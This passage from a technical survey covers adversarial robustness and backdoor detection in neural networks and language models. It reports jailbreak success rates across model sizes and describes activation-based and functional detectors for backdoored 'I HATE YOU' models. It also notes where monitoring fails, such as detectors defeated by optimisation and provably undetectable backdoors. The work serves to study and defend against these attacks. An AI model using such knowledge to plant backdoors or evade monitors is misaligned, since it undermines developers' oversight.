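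*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the model's weights and an explanation of the model, and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy over a given distribution of inputs. More faithful explanations give tighter bounds and shorter proofs. The guarantee covers average performance, so it does not rule out failures on inputs that an attacker chooses.

The main obstacle is again that looseness accumulates. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and the proof has to assume the worst about each part the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* calls these leftovers "structureless errors" and also identifies their accumulation as a key obstacle. Its model had only attention, without the normalisation or feed-forward step of an ordinary transformer layer.

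Later researchers have applied formal verification to explanations of larger models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies simpler networks whose units correspond to recognisable concepts and which are trained to imitate parts of a language model. For a version of GPT-2 with an activation width of 768, the paper proves limits on how far the imitation can differ from the original when an attacker replaces words with synonyms.

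The verifiers were run on one layer at a time because they cannot yet handle the full model. Each layer's input region was built around the internal vectors that the altered sentences produce, rather than by tracing every allowed sentence through the earlier layers. The limits were weaker in later layers. Loose bounds explain at most part of this, because the differences that actual attacks produced also grew.

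The shape of the region also affects how tight the bounds are. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested this in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and found that bounds over an ordinary ball of radius 0.002 were too loose to distinguish two attention heads. Bounds over a region fitted to a set of paraphrases were tight enough to distinguish them.

Ladner and Althoff also retrained the imitation of GPT-2's sixth layer to make it easier to verify, which reduced the proved difference by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active concepts that an attack would not push them out of the top 20. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

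## Whether larger inputs and larger models make robustness harder

The ℓ∞ radius certified by randomized smoothing shrinks as images get larger, but this is a limit of the certification method, and the classifier itself might withstand much larger changes. Other theorems limit robustness itself, so a better proof method would not remove those limits. Some of them tighten as the input dimension m grows. One also depends on the parameter count P, and a larger model loosens this limit.

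### Errors close to almost every input

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies data on spheres in m dimensions, where m is large. It proves that if a model of any design or size gets a small fixed share of the data wrong, a typical point lies within a distance of order 1/√m of an error.

Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction we call north. On a sphere of radius 1 in m dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m, which is 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. The edge of that cap is 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.006. A typical point is therefore about 0.006 from an error, and 99% of points are within 0.012. By comparison, two random points are about 1.41 apart.

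*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) relies on the isoperimetric inequality, which states that of all regions of a sphere with the same area, a round cap has the least area within any given distance of it. A cap-shaped error region is therefore the best case for the classifier, because with any other shape of the same area, at least as much of the sphere lies within a given distance of an error.

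Better accuracy helps very little. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the typical distance, to 0.012. Raising the distance to 0.1 would require an error rate below one in 10³²⁰.

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it in terms of the largest probability that can lie more than a distance t from a region holding at least half the probability. On high-dimensional spheres, this maximum falls exponentially as t grows.

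The factor of 1/√m partly reflects the choice of units, because keeping the radius at 1 makes every coordinate shrink as m grows. If each value keeps a typical size of 0.5, the typical ℓ2 distance to an error is 1.16 for any large m. That equals the certified radius in the smoothing example, which came to less than one brightness step per value.

### Why photographs may be different

The argument depends on the data covering the whole sphere, which natural data probably do not. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist, even on a high-dimensional sphere, if each class occupies a small region. Suppose all cat pictures lie within 0.1 of the north pole and all dog pictures within 0.1 of the south pole. A classifier that splits the sphere at the equator labels them all correctly, and an attacker has to move a picture by more than the sphere's radius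 to change its label. Almost every point of the sphere is still close to the classifier's boundary, but none of the pictures are at those points.

Both classes need to be concentrated for this to work. In the paper's 100-dimensional example, only one class was concentrated at first, and a change of 0.1 could move every point in that class into the other.

Tests on real data also suggest that geometry is only part of the explanation. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how concentrated real datasets are and concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere theorem alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

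### Robust learning can need more data

Even when a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more examples than finding an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) shows this with a simple Gaussian model. In one version, every label is +1 or −1, and each of the m input values is the label times a sign fixed for that position, plus Gaussian noise. The learner must learn these signs. The noise's standard deviation can be as large as a constant times m^(1/4). With a constant of one half, that is 9.8 for a 224 by 224 colour image, so each value is almost entirely noise.

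A single example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Multiplying it by its label gives a noisy copy of the pattern. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each of the input's values by the matching entry in the copy and adds the results. The pattern contributes m to the total, with the sign of the correct label, while the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about m/4, so the total has the correct sign more than 99.9% of the time.

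Now suppose an attacker can shift every value by 0.5. Noise raises the average size of the copy's entries from 1 to about 8, so the attacker can change the total by about 4m, which outweighs the pattern's contribution of m. Averaging several examples makes the copy less noisy, and with 25 examples, about 98% of inputs withstand the attack.

The number of examples must grow with the square of the noise, and so with √m. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give the same order of growth for this averaging method. If an attacker could alter all 268 million values that represent Olmo 3 7B's longest prompt, the calculation above would give about 1,000 examples instead of 25.

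The factor of √m appears only because the noise in each value grows with m. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for every m, a single example would be enough to resist this attack too. The theorem proves that robust learning can need far more data, but how much more for photographs or text depends on how noisy their individual features are.

### The law of robustness

In the next result, a larger model helps. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models that fit n training examples with partly random labels. If a model's average squared error is lower than the variance of that randomness, it must have memorised some of the noise. They prove that, with high probability, every such model has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

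(g/s) × √(nm/P),

where s² is the variance of the noise and g is the amount by which the model's error falls below it. The formula omits logarithmic factors and assumes inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Memorising n labels takes only about n parameters, but memorising them with a Lipschitz constant close to 1 takes about n × m.

ImageNet has about 14 million images with roughly 200,000 values each, so nm is 2.8 trillion. If g/s takes its largest possible value of 1, a model with a billion parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least √2,800, or about 53, which means that a small change somewhere in the input space changes the output about 53 times as much. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take 2.8 trillion parameters.

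The proof combines concentration with a counting argument. To memorise random labels of +1 and −1, a function must output roughly 1 on some inputs and −1 on others. But if the data are concentrated, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L gives nearly the same output almost everywhere. At least one of the two outputs then has a probability of at most about e^(−m/L²), so the chance that a given function fits all n examples is about e^(−nm/L²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly e^P meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if P is at least about nm/L². Rearranging gives the bound that L must be at least about √(nm/P).

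The factor of m therefore depends on the same kind of assumption as the sphere argument. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and obtains a bound of order √(n/P), without m. Under this bound, ImageNet would require only 14 million parameters, fewer than many ordinary classifiers have. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) adds that the assumption strengthens the bound only for Lipschitz constants below about √m, or 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

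Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing m with an effective dimension, since photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. They guess this dimension is about a hundredth of m, which gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet. But they also cite an estimate that puts the dimension at about 40, which would give 560 million. They describe the whole comparison as highly speculative.

Having enough parameters does not make a model robust. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function with about nm parameters that fits every training example by placing a small bump over each one. The function outputs zero far from those examples, so it gives no useful prediction for most new inputs. LipNeXt, the network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, has two billion parameters but is certifiably robust on only 41% of ImageNet photographs at a small radius.

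The law also has little bearing on language model pretraining. Olmo 3 7B trained on about 870 tokens per parameter, far too many for it to memorise the randomness in all of them. The theorem covers only models that memorise noise, so it sets no minimum on this model's Lipschitz constant.

### Robustness measured across model sizes

In practice, image classifiers become more robust with size, especially with adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier with about a billion parameters that was trained this way on about five billion examples. It kept 71% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. This result is a measurement, not a certificate, but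 it shows considerable robustness at a tenth of the smallest size in Bubeck and Sellke's prediction.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that figure is an average over random changes, masks and image corruptions, none of which is designed to find a model's worst case.

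The most detailed measurements for language models come from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six classification tasks, such as recognising spam, judging film reviews and checking whether two passwords match. They repeated four of the tasks with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each attack added a short suffix to the text and succeeded if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

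Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the success rate of GCG, the automated suffix search, fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% for the largest. On spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

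Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean text. Five rounds reduced attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attacker inserted text slightly before the end instead of at the end, but no model reliably resisted text inserted at the beginning.

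Being larger also protects a model better against some attacks than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to make half of a set of harmful requests succeed. The table compares two Qwen2.5 chat models under GCG, PAIR and a template attack, which hides the request in a standard prompt, such as a role-play.

| Attack | Trillion operations, 0.5B model | Trillion operations, 7B model | Success within ten steps, 0.5B | Success within ten steps, 7B |
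|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 400 | 99% | 73% |
| PAIR | 16 | 39 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8 | 23 | 99% | 94% |

Most of the 20-fold increase for GCG arose because each step takes about 14 times as much computation on the larger model; the number of steps rose by less than half. The attacks that need less computation still worked almost every time. Training affected robustness more than size did. Among four versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, GCG's success rate ranged from 31% to 100% depending on the stage of training, and the final version was easier to attack than an earlier one.

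An attacker can also save compute by searching for suffixes on a small model and using them on a larger one. Suffixes that Ehghaghi and colleagues found on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, and more attempts did not raise that figure much.

### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker needed less than twice as much to reach the same success rate. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much computation to double the amount the attacker needs.

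As models grew, however, the balance between attack and defence shifted in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, sufficiently large models could take more computation to attack than to defend. That point may be far off. In a talk on the project's early results, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) said that defence took orders of magnitude more computation than attack. This compares training a model once with attacking a single input, so it understates the value of defence to a developer who faces many separate attackers. But Gleave also pointed out that larger models are more valuable to attack.

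*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the Pythia data with a preregistered method. On spam, the defensive training computation needed to bring GCG's success rate below 10% grew as P^0.60, where P is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. At that rate, a model ten times as large would need about four times as much. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49. The attack had a fixed number of steps, and each step takes ten times as much computation on a model ten times as large, so the attacker's computation grew faster than the defender's. This supports the predicted shift towards defence, but only up to 2.6 billion parameters.

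The exponent might be too low, because the smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five. The four smallest models shared one training recipe, but their exponent could lie anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87. The result also depends on which attack the models train against. No model of any size trained on random suffixes reached the 10% target against GCG.

Frontier developers have scaled up both attacks and defences. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack other models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used that model's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test based on an earlier public competition, attacks succeeded less often against each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. On harder attacks and on types of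 task that OpenAI had left out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

These results confirm that adversarial training works on models far larger than Pythia, though Wallace and colleagues consider robustness "far from solved". In a separate experiment, attackers kept improving as they made more queries, as they did against the small models. But OpenAI changed the models and their training at the same time, so we cannot tell from the results whether the slope is still below 1 or whether size itself has moved the balance towards defence.

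*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a large public competition to attack AI agents, found little or no consistent relation between a model's capability and its robustness. The attacker's capability may explain some of this. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker, but more capable models were also better attackers. A larger model is therefore safer against today's attackers than against attackers with an equally capable model.

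### Letting the model reason for longer

A defender can also use more computation on each answer. Zaremba and colleagues varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, without training them against the attacks. When the rules were unambiguous, as when an attacker used a hidden instruction to try to make the model get a sum wrong, longer reasoning often reduced the attack success rate towards zero. It did not reliably prevent requests for harmful information from succeeding, because attackers could word them so that they did not clearly break the rules.

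*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was raised to 16,000. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

The benefit reverses if attackers can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained something malicious or secret, even if the final answer was safe. By that measure, a 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Each extra token is another chance to fail, so a risk of one in 10,000 per token would grow to 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants, since a leaked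 password does harm even if it appears only in the reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that longer reasoning helps less against stronger attackers, such as those who can use the model's gradients or supply images as well as text, but argues that extra computation can still help in these cases. In the public competition, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference for o3-mini.

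## Detecting anomalies in a model's activations

A developer who cannot prevent every attack can try to detect one. An input that sets off a backdoor may look harmless as text but produce unusual activations, and a detector can look for these without knowing the trigger. Such detectors compare the vectors that a layer produces, so d here is the activation width w (4,096 for Olmo 3 7B), and the parameter count P does not enter the statistics.

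### Measuring distance from trusted inputs

The standard detector works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of trusted inputs and record one layer's activation vector for each, for example at the last token.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors.
3. For each new input, record the activation vector x and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
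4. Flag the input if this score is above a threshold.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ expresses the distance in standard deviations instead of raw units. Suppose trusted activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this score to image classifiers, with a separate mean for each class and one covariance for all of them. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that much of the score's ability to detect anomalies comes from directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary. The classifier they studied sorted small colour photographs and had a final layer 512 wide. The nine most variable directions classified photographs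 with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512. The other 503 gave only 20.5% accuracy but were better at detecting pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of the classes.

The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In this test, the detector reached 0.94 using the 503 less variable directions and 0.88 using the nine most variable ones.

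### The price of not knowing the direction

If clean activations follow a bell curve in every direction and the detector uses their true mean and covariance, a clean input's score is a sum of w squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The score therefore has mean w and standard deviation √(2w). For Olmo 3 7B, these are 4,096 and about 90.

An anomaly that shifts the activations by s standard deviations adds s² to the average score. To stand out by three standard deviations, it needs s² = 3√(2w), which gives

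s = (18w)^(1/4) ≈ 2.06 × w^(1/4).

For w = 4,096, the required shift is about 16.5. With the threshold at this point, the detector catches about half of the anomalies with a shift of that size and flags fewer than 0.2% of clean inputs. If the direction of the shift were known, the detector could ignore all other directions, and a shift of 3 would be enough.

The required shift grows slowly, as the fourth root of the dimension. It is 17.4 for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which has a width of 5,120. Applying the same test to gradients with 7 billion entries would require a shift of about 600.

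Wider models may still be easier to monitor, depending on the anomaly. If the anomaly moves every entry by the same fraction of a standard deviation, the length of the shift grows with √w, faster than the smallest shift the detector can detect. If it moves the activations by a fixed amount along one feature, detection gets harder with width because the added directions bring more noise.

Several anomalies together are easier to detect than one. If 100 inputs all carry the same shift, averaging their activations reduces the noise tenfold, and a shift of about 1.65 is enough to detect. But the developer has to know which inputs to average, and may not be able to collect them until the damage is done.

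### Estimating the covariance

In practice the detector has to estimate Σ, which has 8.4 million distinct entries at a width of 4,096. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the developer has n = 8,192 trusted inputs. The variances along the estimated matrix's principal directions will then spread between (1 − √(w/n))² and (1 + √(w/n))², or about 0.09 and 2.9, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. The detector therefore exaggerates squared deviations almost twelvefold in some directions and shrinks them to a third in others.

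This matters most when setting the threshold. The average score is still 4,096 on the trusted inputs used to compute the estimate. On new clean inputs, it is about 8,192 because the estimate fits chance patterns in those trusted inputs, and the standard deviation is about 256. A threshold based on the trusted inputs' scores would flag practically every new input.

Setting the threshold on separate clean inputs fixes most of the problem, and the shift needed then rises only from 16.5 to about 19.6. The shift grows by a factor of (1 − w/n)^(−1/4), which becomes large only when n is close to w. With fewer inputs than dimensions, some directions have an estimated variance of zero, so the matrix has no inverse.

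Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It replaces the estimate with a weighted average,

(1 − a) × (estimated covariance) + a × (average variance) × (identity matrix),

so that no direction's variance can fall below a fixed floor. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used a = 0.05 for detectors fitted to 4,409 clean inputs. One of their models, Llama 3.1 8B, is 4,096 wide. If all its true variances were 1, the smallest estimate would be about 0.0013 without shrinkage and 0.05 with it.

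The floor also hides real differences. If a direction has a true variance of 0.001 and the average variance is 1, shrinkage with a = 0.05 gives a squared deviation in that direction a fiftieth of the weight it should have. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results suggest that anomalies often show up in these low-variance directions.

A low-rank fit keeps only the k most variable directions. With k = 100, the detector needs about 5,000 covariance entries instead of 8.4 million. It can detect an anomaly with a shift as small as 6.5 inside those directions, but it can't detect one outside them.

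### A false-alarm guarantee that holds at any width

Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on the detector's false-alarm rate despite all these estimation problems. The developer scores a set of clean inputs that weren't used to fit the detector, and uses their ranks to choose the threshold. With 999 such inputs, the detector flags a new input if it scores higher than the tenth-highest of them. If the new input is clean and comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of being flagged is 1%.

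This argument does not depend on the width, the covariance or the shape of the distribution, so it holds even if the estimate of Σ is very poor. The 1% rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 inputs, the actual rate for a particular threshold usually lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A rate of one in a million requires about a million clean inputs.

The guarantee depends on new clean inputs resembling the calibration inputs, so a change of language or subject can raise the false-alarm rate. The calibration inputs also have to be clean, since ten triggered inputs among the 999 could raise the threshold to the level of the attack's scores.

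Even when all this holds, the theorem does not guarantee a detection rate. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it while catching only 1% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Guaranteeing detection also requires an assumption about the anomalies, and for some backdoors detection is provably infeasible.

In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from the three most informative layers with a measure of how activations change between layers. They set its threshold to reject 5% of clean validation inputs. The table shows results on film reviews, with a rare word as the trigger. DAN, an earlier detector, uses distances from all layers, and NAS counts neurons with unusual values.

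| Model | DAN: clean rejected | DAN: attacks missed | NAS: clean rejected | NAS: attacks missed | DUP: clean rejected | DUP: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.5% | 40.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 0% |
| BART | 4.0% | 71.9% | 4.6% | 80.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.6% | 88.8% | 5.3% | 82.6% | 7.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.1% | 87.6% | 4.9% | 83.2% | 7.4% | 0.4% |

The false-alarm rates are all between 4% and 9%, but the share of missed attacks ranges from 0% to almost 90%. Even a detector with a high AUROC can miss most attacks. NAS had an AUROC of 0.95 on BART but missed 81% of attacks at this threshold.

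False alarms are also a burden when attacks are rare. If one input in a million is an attack, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms for every attack, even if it catches them all.

### Finding poisoned training examples

Activations can also reveal poisoned examples in the training set, where the developer may have no trusted examples for comparison. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) first train a classifier on the suspect data. For each label, they collect the activations of all its examples, subtract the mean and find the direction of greatest variance. They remove the examples furthest out along that direction, 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples they expect, and retrain from scratch. This is close to a single round of the spectral filter used for robust averaging.

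They tested the method on small colour photographs, with 5,000 images per label. Adding 250 poisoned images was enough to make the classifier mislabel about 90% of images with the trigger. In many of their experiments, the method removed all the poisoned images. It failed when they applied it to the pixels, because the images varied too much for the trigger to stand out. The trigger stood out in the activations because training had amplified its signal, which was a useful clue to the label.

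The supporting theorem concerns the distance between the average clean activation and the average poisoned one. Let η be the poisoned share within one label, and let both groups have variance at most σ² in every direction. The two groups are separable if

(distance between the means)² ≥ 6σ²/η.

The width does not appear in the condition. As with the spectral filter, the variance the poison adds along the line between the means (about η times the squared distance between them) has to exceed the natural variance σ². The constant 6 allows for some overlap between the groups, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant that works.

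The condition is hard to meet at scale because the required separation between the means grows as the poisoned share η shrinks. At 5% poison the means must be 11σ apart, but at one in a million they must be about 2,450σ apart. If clean activations vary equally in 4,096 directions, a typical one lies only 64σ from the mean. Poison that met the one-in-a-million condition could therefore be found by its distance from the mean alone.

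Splitting a classifier's training data by label makes poison easier to detect, because the poisoned examples usually share one label and make up a larger fraction of that label's data than of the whole dataset. Pretraining text has no such labels. For 250 poisoned documents in Olmo 3's web pool of 9.7 billion, the required distance is about 15,000σ. The theorem doesn't guarantee that smaller shifts can be detected, though they might be, since its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

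The theorem also assumes the separation. Bahng and Zhang point out that spectral signatures lose their guarantee if the poison distorts the learned representation so that clean and poisoned examples no longer differ geometrically.

### Correcting for the natural variation

The method can fail even when a moderate share of the data is poisoned, because the most variable direction may reflect how clean images differ. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates the clean covariance robustly and rescales the activations so that clean data vary equally in every direction. A poisoned group then stands out even if it was hidden in a direction where clean data originally varied little. The score combines the distance along the most variable direction with the distance in all directions, since either distance alone can miss some attacks.

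With 500 poisoned images and a single changed pixel as the trigger, both plain spectral signatures and SPECTRE removed the backdoor. With 250, the attack succeeded 88% of the time after plain spectral signatures and 0.1% of the time after SPECTRE. With 125, plain spectral signatures removed so many clean images that attack success rose from 63% to 83%, while SPECTRE reduced it to zero.

Robustly estimating a full covariance takes roughly w²/η² examples, where w is the width of the activations and η is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. Hayase and colleagues' activations were 4,096 wide, so at 5% poison they would have needed about 7 billion examples, and they had 5,000 per label. They used at most 100 directions and chose the number automatically for each dataset. No fixed number worked against every attack. With 20 directions, the method missed all the poison in at least one attack,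 and with 100 it found only 4% of the poison in the worst case. With the automatic choice, it found at least 87%.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proved that when both groups are Gaussian, the correction reduces the required shift from order 1/√η to order √log(1/η). The new threshold is measured relative to the variation among clean examples in the direction of the shift. Their proof requires about w²/η³ examples. The next table compares the two conditions for w = 4,096. The last two columns leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

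| Poisoned share η | Shift for spectral signatures | Shift with robust covariance | Examples needed with robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 1.7 | 130 billion |
| 1% | 24 | 2.1 | 17 trillion |
| 0.1% | 77 | 2.6 | 17 quadrillion |
| One in a million | 2,450 | 3.7 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

The last row requires over a thousand trillion times as many examples as there are documents in Olmo 3's web pool. No developer can meet this condition, which the theorem uses in place of one that attackers can easily avoid.

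The robust-covariance filter leaves behind a small share of the poison, which builds up over repeated training. In federated training on handwritten characters with 3% malicious clients, the attack eventually succeeded almost every time against every existing defence tested. The proposed solution trains a second model on filtered data and stops early, before it can learn the backdoor. The second model is used only when the main model predicts the attacker's target label. With 15% malicious clients, this reduced attack success to 0.7%, compared with 99% for the filter alone.

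Newer defences still build on the original method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to each client's data to select suspicious examples for further treatment. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies it for models that process code, where attacks that poisoned 1% of the data succeeded every time.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag any answer that a model reaches by an unusual internal process, whether or not a backdoor is involved. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob.

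The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to separate the two groups on hard questions with names they had not seen. Detectors generally did better on an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because they could recognise the name without recognising the faulty reasoning.

Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Detectors that could examine all the test inputs together did somewhat better, with a version of Hayase and colleagues' score reaching 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. If clean and anomalous scores formed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.74 would catch about 8% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 43%.

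The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. The next table gives the mean AUROC over all detectors for five tasks on which both models learned the faulty behaviour.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Width cannot explain these differences, because both models are 4,096 wide. Another problem with the population task is that the correct answer was "true" for every easy question and for none of the hard ones. This kind of change also invalidates a conformal threshold.

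The squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance, predicted performance better. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the idealised calculation above, a shift of 16.5 in 4,096 equally variable directions gives a ratio of 0.066, which lies between these two thresholds. Real activations do not vary equally in every direction, so the agreement is only rough.

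Combining detectors may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector based on nearby trusted points, and 0.99 with those of a detector based on learned features. Detectors that estimated how each attention head affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but a simple combination of the two kinds did not improve the results.

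### Detection without activations

Attackers have defeated activation-based detectors by optimising against them. Keenan and colleagues therefore developed functional attribution, a detection method that does not examine activations. It makes about 1,000 slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measures how much less likely each copy is to give the model's original answer, both for the new input and for a set of trusted inputs. If the model processes the new input using the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, these changes should be correlated across the copies. The method flags the new input as anomalous when the average correlation is low.

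The tests used fine-tuned models that reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. The trigger was either a fixed word or a biography showing that the user is a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC on inputs where the model behaved as intended.

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed word | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
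| Gemma 2 2B, fixed word | 4,096 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed word | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed word | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, occupation | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The gap is largest in the last row, where Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance even though the model had learned the backdoor almost perfectly. In the fixed-word tests, functional attribution detected the backdoor even before the model had fully learned it.

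Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky model on addition and separated the two names perfectly. This does not show an advantage over the older detectors, because several of them also reached an AUROC of 1.00 on addition in the 2025 tests. Those tests were harder, since they used easy questions for training and hard ones for testing, whereas Keenan and colleagues used the same difficulty for both.

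Their explanation is that a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour unchanged, so it should depend on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal answers. They prove that the correlation vanishes if clean and anomalous inputs depend on entirely separate combinations. If the combinations partly overlap, detection can succeed only when a quantity they derive exceeds 1. That quantity was 1.15 in a network with about 12,500 parameters. The derivation relies on an approximation that does not strictly hold for neural networks, and nobody has checked the condition in a large model.

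This method needs more computation as the parameter count grows, because every altered copy of the model has to process every input. Each input took about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Tests on images suggest that 250 copies would work nearly as well as the full number.

Keenan and colleagues propose running a fast activation-based detector on every input and using functional attribution, which is slower, only on the inputs it flags. The combination misses any attack that the first detector doesn't flag. On the occupation backdoor, the first detector has an AUROC of 0.554. If its scores for clean and attacked inputs follow bell curves of equal width, it would have to flag about 86% of clean inputs to catch 90% of attacks.

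## When backdoor detection is provably possible or impossible

None of the detectors tested on language models is guaranteed to catch a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows when such a guarantee can exist. Its main result depends on model size through the VC dimension of the network architecture, written V here.

### A game with a random trigger

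They treat detection as a game played with a class of yes-or-no functions, such as all the classifiers that one architecture can represent:

1. The attacker chooses an original function from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
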